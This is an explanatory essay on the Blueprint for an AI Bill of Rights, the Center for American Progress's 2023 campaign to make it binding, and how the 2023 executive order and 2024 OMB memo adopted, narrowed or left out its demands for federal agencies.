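# The Center for American Progress and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

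## What the Blueprint says and how CAP came to support it

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published in October 2022. It contains five principles for protecting people when software helps decide whether they get a job, a loan, medical treatment or a government benefit. The Blueprint had no legal force. In April 2023 the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive policy institute in Washington, D.C., called on President Biden to give it legal force through an executive order. Alondra Nelson, who had led the drafting at OSTP, was by then a fellow at CAP.

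Neither OSTP nor CAP regulates companies. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, and the office also coordinates policy among federal agencies. CAP is outside government, so its proposals take effect only if officials adopt them, though Axios called it an influential think tank in *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

### The five principles

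OSTP's term "automated system" covers any software or process that uses computation to make or help make a decision, with or without machine learning. The principles apply wherever such a system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. That includes a tenant-screening tool but not a web-hosting service. OSTP chose this broad scope because definitions of AI go out of date quickly and because fairly crude software can do the same damage as sophisticated software.

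Under "safe and effective systems", OSTP dealt with tools that do not work as promised. One example is a commercial model used at hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently and reported in 2021 that it fell short of its developer's claims, while its false alarms made staff less attentive. OSTP recommended testing systems before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real ones, and requiring them to perform at least as well as the existing human procedure. It said the possible outcomes had to include a decision not to deploy.

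The principle on algorithmic discrimination covers systems that unjustifiably disadvantage people because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. One company's hiring tool, which had learned from a mostly male workforce, marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". OSTP's main safeguard is disparity testing, in which an organization measures how its system treats different demographic groups, before launch and during use, and looks for a version with smaller gaps. If the organization keeps using a system that disfavors a group, it should write down why, and if it cannot reduce the gap adequately, it should reconsider using the system.

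As an example of a data privacy problem, the Blueprint describes breathing machines for people with sleep apnea that sent usage data to patients' insurers. The insurers could then refuse to pay for the device, and the patients did not know that anyone except their doctor could see the data. OSTP recommended that an insurer that receives health data to pay for care use it only for that purpose. It also rejected the usual defense that the customer clicked "agree", because it did not think terms of service protected privacy adequately.

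The notice and explanation principle is about knowing that a system exists. In one case, an older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded home care, and the client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness at a court hearing revealed that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. OSTP wanted people to receive an explanation with the decision or soon afterwards. For high-stakes decisions, it wanted organizations to use only models whose full behavior they can explain in advance. This standard would seem to rule out most large neural networks for such decisions.

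The last principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", would let people turn to a human instead of an automated system. A fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies, and they lost wages and tax refunds before any person reviewed their cases. OSTP recommended human review, with the reviewer's decision taking effect throughout the system and reversing the earlier consequences. For systems that can withhold wages, that review should be immediate or, where possible, come before the harm.

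The Blueprint's wording leaves much open to interpretation. It says people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and organizations should publish their evaluations "whenever possible". These phrases work in a statement of values, but anyone turning the text into law would have to define them.

### What "nonbinding" meant

The Blueprint opens with a long legal disclaimer, which OSTP also posted separately as *About this Document*. OSTP described the paper there as "non-binding" and said it did not constitute government policy.

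In the hiring tool example, the company could without penalty skip the disparity testing that the Blueprint recommended. Following every recommendation gave it no legal protection either, since OSTP warned that adopting the principles might not satisfy existing law. A woman the tool had rejected could still sue under the civil rights laws, but the Blueprint itself gave her no rights. Federal agencies were also free to ignore the Blueprint. OSTP stated that the principles did not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence.

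OSTP wrote that the Constitution or existing statutes already required some of the protections, while others would need new laws or policies. It took no position on any bill then before Congress.

In 2022 the administration chose to work through existing agencies. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), senior officials expected each sector to be handled separately, with the health department overseeing enforcement in health care and the housing department in housing. On launch day the White House published a list of agency actions, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*. Some were firm, such as a proposed rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, but many were promises of guidance, toolkits or further study. Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*,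 called them "only a down payment".

### Four ways to make a principle binding

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it binds federal agencies. It can reach companies through the terms of federal contracts, but it can impose duties on them directly only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. A later president can revoke it, as happened to Biden's 2023 AI order. Congress can override most orders, and courts can block unlawful ones. An order can stay in force under a new president. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set nine principles for agencies' use of AI, and OSTP reported in 2022 that agencies were still bringing their systems into line with it or retiring them.

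The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies spend money and run themselves. Its memoranda, including the AI memos of 2024 and 2025, turn statutes and executive orders into instructions with deadlines and required procedures. They bind agencies, and they affect a company only when an agency writes the requirements into a contract with it as a supplier. OMB can replace a memorandum without a vote in Congress or a public rulemaking, so a new administration can rewrite the instructions within months. Where a statute requires OMB to issue guidance on a subject, however, OMB can change the guidance but cannot eliminate it.

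Regulations are harder to make and remove. An agency can issue one only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and it normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. The finished rule can legally bind private companies. To withdraw it, the agency generally has to repeat the same procedure and give reasons. Courts can also strike a rule down, and Congress can cancel it.

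A statute can do the most, because Congress can use one to bind both agencies and companies and to let injured people sue. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, for example, a court can order a federal agency to correct a person's record or pay damages. Two credit statutes require lenders, in certain circumstances, to notify people whom they turn down, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken the position that lenders must still explain their decisions when they use an algorithm they do not understand. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, although courts can hold it unconstitutional. States also pass statutes, such as the Illinois law that requires companies to give written notice before they collect biometric data, but federal law can preempt, or override, them.

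The actions a president can take quickly mostly affect the government's own use of AI, and a successor can reverse them just as quickly. Imposing a general duty on private employers, insurers or landlords requires Congress, or an agency to which Congress has already given that power.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, is a separate, voluntary method for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system during its design, development and use. Congress told NIST to develop it, and NIST was still writing it when the Blueprint came out. The framework starts with how an organization manages its risks, while the Blueprint starts with what a person affected by a system should be able to expect.

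### Alondra Nelson, the consultation and CAP

Nelson is a sociologist who studies science, technology and inequality. She joined OSTP in 2021 as deputy director for science and society, and for eight months she also performed the director's duties. The idea for the Blueprint became public in October 2021, when she and Eric Lander, then OSTP's director and the president's science adviser, made the case for it in the *Wired* article *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021).

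A year of consultation followed. OSTP asked for written evidence on biometric technologies and received 130 responses, including some from the American Civil Liberties Union and companies such as Palantir and Clearview AI. Two public listening sessions drew about 300 people. By Nelson's count, more than 30 federal agencies, departments and other units worked on the project.

CAP was involved from early on. OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) announced six public panels, each with an outside co-host, and CAP co-hosted the one on health care. CAP's release on the event, *Artificial Intelligence Must Help Advance Health Equity and Reduce Systemic Inequalities*, records a difference of opinion. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, described an algorithm that put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients for extra care, and he complained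 that the country had no system for regulating algorithms like the one it has for drugs. Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worried that treating AI as a medical device would draw attention to accuracy and access and away from the underlying assumptions about race and class.

The Blueprint includes what appears to be Obermeyer's case, in which an algorithm used past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them at the same level of illness. The example is weak evidence of CAP's influence, because the research was well known before the panel met. OSTP also listed CAP among the dozens of organizations it had met with privately, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce.

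The Blueprint lists no authors. Nelson was the lead author in the sense that she directed the effort. She signed the post that launched it, along with Sorelle Friedler, who was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, who was chief of staff of Nelson's division. Others contributed to the text, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had spent 15 months advising OSTP and whom Hendrix interviewed in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

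CAP may have responded to the Blueprint in October 2022, but a statement from that time is hard to find. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022), a collection of praise for the Blueprint, includes statements from civil rights groups such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. CAP's public campaign came in spring 2023.

Nelson left OSTP in early 2023 and returned to her professorship at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, New Jersey. CAP also made her a distinguished senior fellow, with a role covering science, data, the economy and democracy, according to *CAP Welcomes Dr. Alondra Nelson as a Distinguished Senior Fellow*. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Joins CAP as Distinguished Senior Fellow* dates the announcement to about 2 March, when she was due to speak at a CAP event on technology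 regulation. CAP called for an executive order less than eight weeks later.

Nelson still appears to be a distinguished senior fellow at CAP. Her CAP profile listed that title in November 2026, although profile pages can be out of date. When Hendrix and Tucker (2026) introduced her that October in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, they mentioned only her Princeton positions.

CAP was therefore promoting a document whose lead author was now its own fellow. Its praise for the Blueprint cannot count as an outside assessment, and readers of its reports should know about the connection. But Nelson did not bring the subject to CAP. Patrick Gaspard, CAP's president, had closed the health care panel with her in November 2021, about fifteen months before she arrived, and had argued there that government had a part to play in making access to new technology fair. Her appointment looks more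 like a result of this shared interest than its cause, though she may well have strengthened it. Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, wrote the report behind the April 2023 demand.

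## CAP's case for making the principles binding

CAP's argument for an executive order starts with social media. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Conner (2023) thought the United States was about to repeat that experience, with companies again bringing a powerful technology to an unprepared public and the government again lacking an adequate response. He expected AI developers, if left to themselves, to race to release products as widely as possible without enough safeguards, and he pointed out that many of their own executives thought self-regulation would not be enough. The report contains little evidence about social media itself, and Conner cited an earlier CAP article for the claim that social media had strained democracies. His comparison is more convincing as a point about incentives, since a company that stops to test its product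 risks losing customers to one that does not.

Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023) put the conclusion more bluntly in a June comment to the Commerce Department, writing that without proper accountability, AI "should simply not exist in an unchecked environment". The White House took a softer approach the following month, announcing voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to The Hill's *Civil society groups urge White House*, the lack of binding commitments left the industry largely to set its own limits.

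In March 2023, some technology leaders signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Conner did not expect competing companies to stop. He added that a pause would not address the full range of harms and would achieve little without a plan of action. For example, pausing the training of new chatbots would not have helped someone whom an existing tenant-screening program had just rejected. Nelson had taken a similar view two weeks earlier in *AI Is Having a Moment*, which CAP published on 11 April, urging policymakers to "act rather than pause".

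Conner thought the Blueprint already gave the government its plan, because OSTP had spent a year consulting on it. He called making federal agencies follow the Blueprint "the obvious next step." He also cited four members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee who wanted to base the committee's work on a rights framework like the Blueprint. They were criticizing their own committee, which had recommended that the White House encourage agencies to use the NIST framework or a similar one.

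The earlier consultation was an advantage because a new set of principles would have taken many more months. But OSTP had consulted people about a voluntary text. In that text, OSTP warned that some principles might not suit some agencies' missions and that particular sectors would probably need their own guidance. Anyone drafting a binding order would have had to settle those questions.

### Why the president, and why the government's own AI

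Conner noted that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. He expected it to regulate AI only once, if at all, and wanted that law to rest on broad principles that would not go out of date. The president could act sooner. CAP repeated the point in May in *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023), proposing that the president issue an order immediately and that Congress have a chance to write the principles into law later.

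In her April article, Nelson also argued that the government could move quickly by using old laws, which are sometimes the fastest tool because they are already in force. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had made clear that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applied to automated hiring software. In Italy, the data protection authority had used a 2018 privacy law to ban ChatGPT until OpenAI explained its data practices. Nelson conceded that existing law might not yet deal with displaced workers, defamatory chatbot output or new forms of disinformation.

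Conner turned this idea into enforcement demands. He wanted each agency to publish a list of its existing powers over AI and a plan for using them aggressively, and to check whether the companies it regulates were using AI in ways that affected its current rules. He also wanted every new federal regulation to include an analysis of how it applied to AI. His example was nursing homes that use AI to set staffing levels, which could violate consumer protection or civil rights statutes. These demands could have affected private companies, but only through powers the agencies already had.

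The last step of the argument appears in a joint letter that the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other organizations, including the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, sent to President Biden and Vice President Harris on 3 August. They expected federal rules to influence the wider market because the federal government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. In CAP's press release on the letter, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public*, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also signed, said that government practice would serve as a model for the private sector and abroad.

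The groups did not explain how this would happen. Presumably, a company that must test its hiring software before an agency will buy it would sell the same version to private employers. The effect should be strongest for products that both agencies and private companies use, and weak for a program that decides who qualifies for food stamps, because no private company needs one. The letter gives no figures for the government's share of the AI market, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

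Industry groups replied that binding rules would be too burdensome and would harm competition, as Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) reported in September. But on 24 October, six days before Biden signed his AI order, Nelson told senators that the lack of regulation was "handcuffing innovation" (*Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, 2023). She said small businesses were holding back and researchers did not know where to focus, because nobody knew what the rules would be. She gave examples of rules that had led to better technology: the Clean Air Act had encouraged the spread of catalytic converters, the Clean Water Act had led to modern wastewater treatment, and federal aviation rules had produced quieter planes.

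These are good examples of regulation helping innovation, but in each case engineers had something they could measure, such as exhaust gases or noise. It is harder to measure whether an explanation is adequate or a hiring tool is fair. The examples therefore support precise rules better than they support broad principles.

Nelson also listed seven points on which she saw growing agreement in Congress, industry and civil society. Most restated the Blueprint, and the others concerned national security and international standards. She went further than the Blueprint on opting out by dropping its qualification "where appropriate". She allowed that people might still disagree about "a specific policy lever", which was the subject of CAP's campaign. She wanted Congress to protect data, support audits, impose a duty of care and ban algorithmic discrimination.

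### Who would have to comply, and by when

CAP's demands expanded between April and August. On 7 July, Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, and Conner responded on CAP's behalf to OSTP's request for views on a national AI strategy (Shahi and Conner 2023). They repeated the April demands and added a call for legislation. The joint letter of 3 August covered more organizations and ruled out exemptions.

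| | Conner, April | Shahi and Conner, July | CAP and eight others, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Follow the Blueprint when buying and using AI | Follow the Blueprint when using AI | Follow the Blueprint, and refuse or stop using systems that fail |
| Federal contractors | Assess their AI tools under the NIST framework | Assess their AI tools under the NIST framework | Follow the Blueprint as well as using the NIST framework |
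| Recipients of federal grants | No demand | No demand | Follow the Blueprint |
| Deadline | Plans in 90 days, implementation by 2024 | Plans in 90 days, implementation by 2024 | Plans in 90 days, full implementation within a year of the order |
| Police and national security | No position on exemptions | No position on exemptions | No exemptions |
| Other private companies | Regulators use their existing powers | Existing powers and a new statute | Existing civil rights law and new regulations |

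In April, Conner proposed that agencies send their plans to a new White House Council on AI, which would coordinate the administration's work. He also proposed using the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, the law behind much of federal purchasing, to extend the requirement to any AI tools that contractors and subcontractors "use or deploy". Read literally, that includes software a contractor uses to hire its own staff, even if it never sells that software to the government. The council that writes the government's purchasing rules would speed up the necessary regulations, and the public would see summaries of the assessments.

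The July letter separated what the president could order from what Congress would have to pass. Shahi and Conner proposed that Congress pass a statute containing two of the five principles: safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination. A duty of care, generally a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, could put the safety principle into effect. The statute would also list specific unlawful practices. A designated regulator, either a new agency or an existing one with more powers, would write and enforce detailed rules for particular technologies or markets. Shahi and Conner wanted the riskiest uses to require government approval before deployment.

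Shahi and Conner designed their proposal partly in response to the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. A statute that only announced broad rights and left the rest to a regulator could fail that test, so they insisted on specific grants of authority. They supported a separate federal law for data privacy. They left the principles about notice and human alternatives out of their proposed AI statute and did not explain why.

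The August proposal's extension to grant recipients may have been the most important change for ordinary people, because states run many benefit programs with federal money. The Blueprint's example of the client who lost home care involved a state's algorithm. Conner's April proposal would not have covered a state agency using such an algorithm, but the August proposal would have if the state had bought the system with a federal grant. It would also have covered local police departments that bought software with federal money.

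The groups ruled out exemptions for federal law enforcement because biased systems there can do severe harm, especially to immigrants and communities of color. The Blueprint, by contrast, made an exception for such work, and OSTP had also said that agencies might have to adjust or omit notice to protect sensitive law enforcement information. An order to follow the Blueprint exactly as written could have preserved those exceptions. The groups did not explain how, without them, an agency could notify the target of a secret investigation.

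The groups also wanted the public to be able to check whether AI systems followed the Blueprint. President Trump's 2020 order already required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. The groups asked for more questions in those inventories for this purpose, and for a yearly report on each agency's progress. They also proposed that, until Congress passed a privacy law, agencies and contractors be required to collect only the personal data they needed to provide a service.

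The campaign grew on 5 September, when the Center for American Progress (2023) and more than 60 organizations, including large unions, sent a second letter repeating the main demands. In October Senator Markey's office (2023) published a letter in which Democratic lawmakers told Biden that the Blueprint would be a strong foundation for his order and cited those organizations' support.

### Why guidance and the NIST framework were not enough

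By August the groups knew that OMB was preparing guidance on agencies' use of AI, but they wrote that this guidance alone could not make the Blueprint binding policy. They wanted the president to issue the requirement and OMB to detail how agencies should carry it out.

In June, CAP had supported a weaker measure when it signed The Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking the administration to make the Blueprint binding "through OMB guidance". In July it also signed The Leadership Conference's comments to OSTP, which made the same request, but CAP's own letter called for an executive order. The most likely reason for the change is that the White House announced in July that it was preparing an order. With an order on the way, the groups had little reason to settle for a lower-level instruction. An order could also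 direct many parts of the government at once, including the agencies that would write new regulations.

The groups wanted agencies and contractors to use the NIST framework and publish summaries of the results, but they did not accept it as a substitute for what they called a "people-first, rights-respecting approach". They did not explain the difference, though it is fairly clear in practice. An agency can use the framework to identify a risk, measure it, assign someone to manage it and then accept it. The groups wanted some findings to prevent the agency from using the system at all.

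CAP was less careful in its publicity about what "binding" meant. In its press release on the July letter, *CAP Urges National AI Strategy to Address Jobs, National Security, Civil Rights*, CAP said an executive order should make the Blueprint "binding U.S. law". An executive order cannot create law in that general sense. In the letter, Shahi and Conner had asked for an order binding only on the federal government's use of AI, and CAP included this narrower wording further down in the press release.

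*Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner 2023), the revised version of their letter, uses the phrase twice, so it was more than a press officer's mistake. The paper calls for a national AI strategy to make the Blueprint law, which is more defensible because a strategy can include legislation. Its detailed proposals still consist of an order for federal agencies and a statute containing two of the principles.

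### A hypothetical benefits tool

The August letter is most specific about algorithmic discrimination. The groups listed five requirements: representative data, an independent impact assessment with results in plain language, equity assessments with disparity testing, accessibility for people with disabilities, and clear oversight. The Blueprint's chapter *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* had described the practices behind these requirements.

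Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy a program that predicts which applicants do not qualify. Before buying it, the agency carries out an equity assessment to identify people the program might treat unfairly. It then examines the data. The developer trained the program on past decisions, mostly from large cities, so it has to add rural cases. It also has to check whether caseworkers were harsher toward some groups, because the program would reproduce that pattern. If the program uses zip codes, the developer tests how closely they track race and removes them if they act as a substitute for it.

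Accessibility testing also shows that the online form closes after twenty minutes, though some applicants with disabilities need longer. The program treats their unfinished forms as a lack of evidence. The developer removes the time limit and tests the form again with people who use screen readers.

The disparity test comes next. The program wrongly rejects 120 of 1,000 qualified Black applicants and 40 of 1,000 qualified white applicants. The developer tries several other models, and the one with the smallest gap wrongly rejects 90 Black applicants and 45 white applicants. An independent evaluator confirms the results, and the agency publishes them in plain language. The agency has also named an official who is responsible for the program and can suspend it.

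Eligible Black applicants are still twice as likely to lose their benefits by mistake, and the developer cannot reduce the gap any further. Under the voluntary Blueprint, the agency should reconsider using the program but can still go ahead. Under the August proposal, the agency would have to refuse the program, because agencies and contractors "cannot deploy or must stop using" systems that do not follow the principles and practices.

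The same rule would apply after launch. Suppose the developer had closed the gap and the agency had bought the program. A year later, the agency changes its medical form, and routine monitoring shows that the program now rejects many deaf applicants who qualify. If the developer cannot fix this, the agency has to withdraw the program and return the decisions to caseworkers.

Despite the phrase "must stop using," an agency might be able to keep using a discriminatory system. The groups did not say how large a gap makes a system discriminatory, or who decides. They asked agencies to follow the Blueprint's practices, which include writing a justification for continuing to use a system that disadvantages a group. An agency could argue that a written justification was enough to comply. The groups acknowledged that the details still needed work.

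A ban could also leave applicants worse off if human caseworkers made more errors than the program. If caseworkers had wrongly rejected 150 of the 1,000 eligible Black applicants, banning the program would leave 60 more of them without benefits. OSTP recommended returning to earlier procedures only where those were fairer, but the August letter has no explicit rule for this case.

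## The case against, and what the federal rules showed

President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023, and in March 2024 OMB issued a memo with detailed instructions for agencies. Critics had doubted that the country needed binding rules, that the Blueprint was precise enough to be turned into them, and that a president's instructions would outlast his term. The order and the memo provide some evidence on each point, although the order was in force for less than 15 months.

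### Voluntary standards or binding rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, made the industry case in *AI OMB Guidance Comments C TEC*, its response to OMB's draft memo. It wanted OMB to align the memo with the NIST framework and warned that a poor approach could slow agencies' adoption of new technology. It also pointed out that there were no technical or professional standards for auditing algorithms. This objection is serious because an agency could pass an audit without fixing the problem if nobody agrees on what the audit should measure.

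Friedler and Selbst (2025) give the most direct reply in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, noting that an organization with a high tolerance for risk can follow the NIST framework faithfully and change little or nothing. Friedler helped write both the Blueprint and the 2024 memo, so the article is partly an insider's account. Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023) supported a mandatory minimum for the same agencies the Chamber was worried about, calling the draft's procedures "both achievable and necessary".

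In *Who Followed the Blueprint*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the public records of 15 federal departments to see how they had treated the voluntary Blueprint in its first year. Only five had mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed an official for responsible AI two months after the Blueprint came out, but did so as part of its plan to comply with President Trump's 2020 order.

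This supports CAP's view that agencies respond to orders more than to white papers. The evidence is limited because, as Lage and colleagues acknowledged, officials who followed the Blueprint had no reason to mention it in public documents. The study also did not cover private companies or the effects of the NIST framework, so it does not settle the Chamber's argument about business.

Biden drew on both the Blueprint and the NIST framework in *Executive Order 14110* (Biden 2023). He told OMB to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and listed practices derived from the two documents, such as checking data quality, reducing discrimination and giving people human review of adverse decisions. In the final memo, OMB made its own list of practices mandatory and only encouraged agencies to take further ideas from the two documents,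 so the Blueprint itself remained voluntary.

### Precise enough to enforce

Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes a December 2022 event where participants discussed whether OSTP had defined the harms too broadly and whether agencies had the resources to do what it recommended. Some panelists wanted separate approaches for health care, housing, education and other sectors.

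OMB received a similar complaint about its draft memo. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 submissions, reported that some commenters thought the definitions would cover harmless software. Some wanted a complete list of covered uses instead, and others wanted levels of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected a complete list because the government does too many different things, and because the same tool can be harmless in one agency and dangerous in another.

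The final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), combines a definition with a partial list. Young, who was OMB's director, defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Much of the wording comes from the Blueprint, as Friedler and Selbst showed, but the test is narrower because it leaves out systems that play only a minor part in a decision.

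OMB then listed 14 categories of use that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting. They included screening tenants, predicting crime, detecting student cheating and deciding who is eligible for benefits. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could overturn the presumption for a particular system after a written risk assessment.

Nine practices applied to all AI that affected safety or rights. Agencies had to assess each system's purpose, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team review it. Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. These included testing for disparities between demographic groups and notifying people who received an adverse decision.

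Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations.

OMB's opt-out rule turned a principle into an instruction. Suppose a federal benefits website scans applicants' faces before it lets them log in, a use OMB presumed to be rights-impacting. OMB replaced the Blueprint's "where appropriate" with a requirement to offer a prominent and convenient way to choose a human alternative, where practicable. An agency did not have to offer this choice if it used the AI solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or for a criminal investigation. Its chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause the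 agency undue hardship.

In August 2023, CAP and its allies left open the problem of human caseworkers who make more mistakes than the program. The fairness waiver partly deals with this. The fraud exception is less satisfactory because an agency could argue that its face scan exists solely to stop fraud. OMB noted, however, that other federal guidance might still require an alternative for identity checks.

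OMB was less precise about results. The memo would have required an agency using the hypothetical benefits program to measure the gap between Black and white applicants and reduce it if it led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity. But the specific duty to stop using the program applied only if the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of *unlawful* discrimination. OMB did not say how large a gap was too large, so the agency's lawyers would probably have had to decide.

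Friedler and Selbst defended this emphasis on procedure. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to predicting suicide risk among veterans. OMB's one technical office could not judge them all, so it had to rely on each agency's expertise.

The 2024 inventories of agencies' AI systems show the problem with that reliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 systems affecting safety or rights and obtained extensions for almost all of them. The assessments it did complete were detailed. It disclosed that its suicide prediction model was becoming less accurate and that clinicians might trust the score too much. The Justice Department reported 140 such systems and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess. It gave this answer even for ShotSpotter, which detects the sound of gunfire,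 although a study funded by the department had raised problems with the technology.

The Justice Department's answers make the Chamber's warning about audits without standards more convincing. OMB had made it reasonably clear which systems needed an assessment, but an agency could still submit a nearly empty one. The inventories were also due after the November 2024 election, so the outgoing administration had little time to demand better answers.

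### CAP's demands and the final text

The government adopted much of what CAP wanted for federal agencies, but less of what it wanted for anyone else.

| CAP's demand in 2023 | The 2023 executive order and the 2024 OMB memo |
|---|---|
| Agencies follow the Blueprint | Fifteen mandatory practices, many of them based on the Blueprint |
| Agencies refuse or stop using systems that fail | Yes, subject to extensions and waivers |
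| A White House council on AI | Yes |
| Contractors follow the Blueprint | The practices cover AI that contractors develop or use on an agency's behalf |
| Grant recipients follow the Blueprint | No; OMB only encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting grant criteria |
| No exemptions for police or national security | Police use covered, with some exceptions; intelligence agencies and national security systems exempt |
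| Full implementation within a year of the order | About 13 months, with extensions of up to another year |

Because of the gap on grants, the memo would not have helped the client in the Blueprint who lost home care. A person wronged by a federal agency was somewhat better off, because the agency had to follow OMB's instructions. But Biden wrote into the order that it created no right anyone could enforce in court, so the person could not sue the agency merely for ignoring those instructions.

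OMB went further than the Blueprint on policing. Brookings had called the Blueprint's exception for law enforcement perhaps its greatest limitation. OMB put facial recognition, crime forecasting and many other police uses on its list of AI presumed to be rights-impacting. The Brennan Center's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance* also asked for an end to the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. OMB refused, citing limits in the order and the statutes behind the memo.

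CAP filed its own comments on the draft, *CAP Draft OMB Comments* (2023), on 5 December. It called the order "a strong start" and praised the list of presumed uses as the first American guide to where AI could do the most harm. It recognized three of the Blueprint's principles in the draft: safety, protection from discrimination and human alternatives. It thought the draft gave too little instruction on notice and left out data privacy.

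CAP's summary, *CAP Highlights Strengths and Needed Clarifications in Comments to OMB AI Guidance*, mentions 13 specific concerns, but that number appears to count every heading in the comments, including two that are mainly praise.

The final memo met CAP's request on notice fairly well. The draft had relied mostly on public inventories, which CAP thought few people would look up. OMB now required agencies to give reasonable and timely notice to people who interact with a service and are likely to be affected by its AI, and to provide them with a direct way to reach any public documentation.

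CAP also worried that chief AI officers could exempt systems too easily. CAP wanted a more senior official to review exemptions. OMB did not add that review, but it agreed to make agencies publish a summary of each exemption and its justification. It also declined to create a process for adding to the list of presumed uses, though it moved that list to an appendix to make updates easier.

Other requests failed. OMB did not add union activity to the list of employment uses or "disability rights" to the definition of rights-impacting AI. CAP had also asked it to clarify that the memo covered grants to state and local governments, but under a footnote in the final version, agencies did not have to apply the practices to those grants.

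OMB also did not add the data privacy rules CAP wanted. According to Friedler and Selbst, some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already served that purpose. They also suggested that privacy was the responsibility of a different part of OMB from the one that wrote the memo.

It is hard to say how much of the outcome CAP caused. The order followed its campaign and included the White House council that Conner had proposed, but presidents often create councils to coordinate large initiatives. Civil rights coalitions and Democratic members of Congress had also asked Biden to base his order on the Blueprint. Many requests about the memo came from several groups. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, attributes one point about exemptions to the center's own comments, CAP's and those of the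 Electronic Privacy Information Center.

The timing also counts against giving CAP too much credit. Congress had told OMB in 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and repeated the instruction in 2022 because OMB had not yet written it. The White House announced on 4 May 2023 that a draft was coming, nine days after Conner's report, so OMB was almost certainly working on it before the report came out. Friedler and Selbst traced the memo to a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers, companies and officials, and did not mention CAP.

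CAP's clearest contribution was probably to organize support. It wrote joint comments on the draft for more than 17 groups, and it signed Public Knowledge's *Big Tent Letter on OMB Comments* (2023) along with two large unions and organizations for people with disabilities. This support may have helped OMB defend the stricter parts of the memo, but there is no direct evidence that CAP changed a particular decision.

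### Lasting without Congress

Brookings had warned early on that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick". One commenter on the draft memo doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using an AI system. OMB replied that its authority came from the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and older laws on managing federal information, as well as Biden's order.

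President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo to fit his AI policy. OMB replaced it on 3 April with a version about a third shorter.

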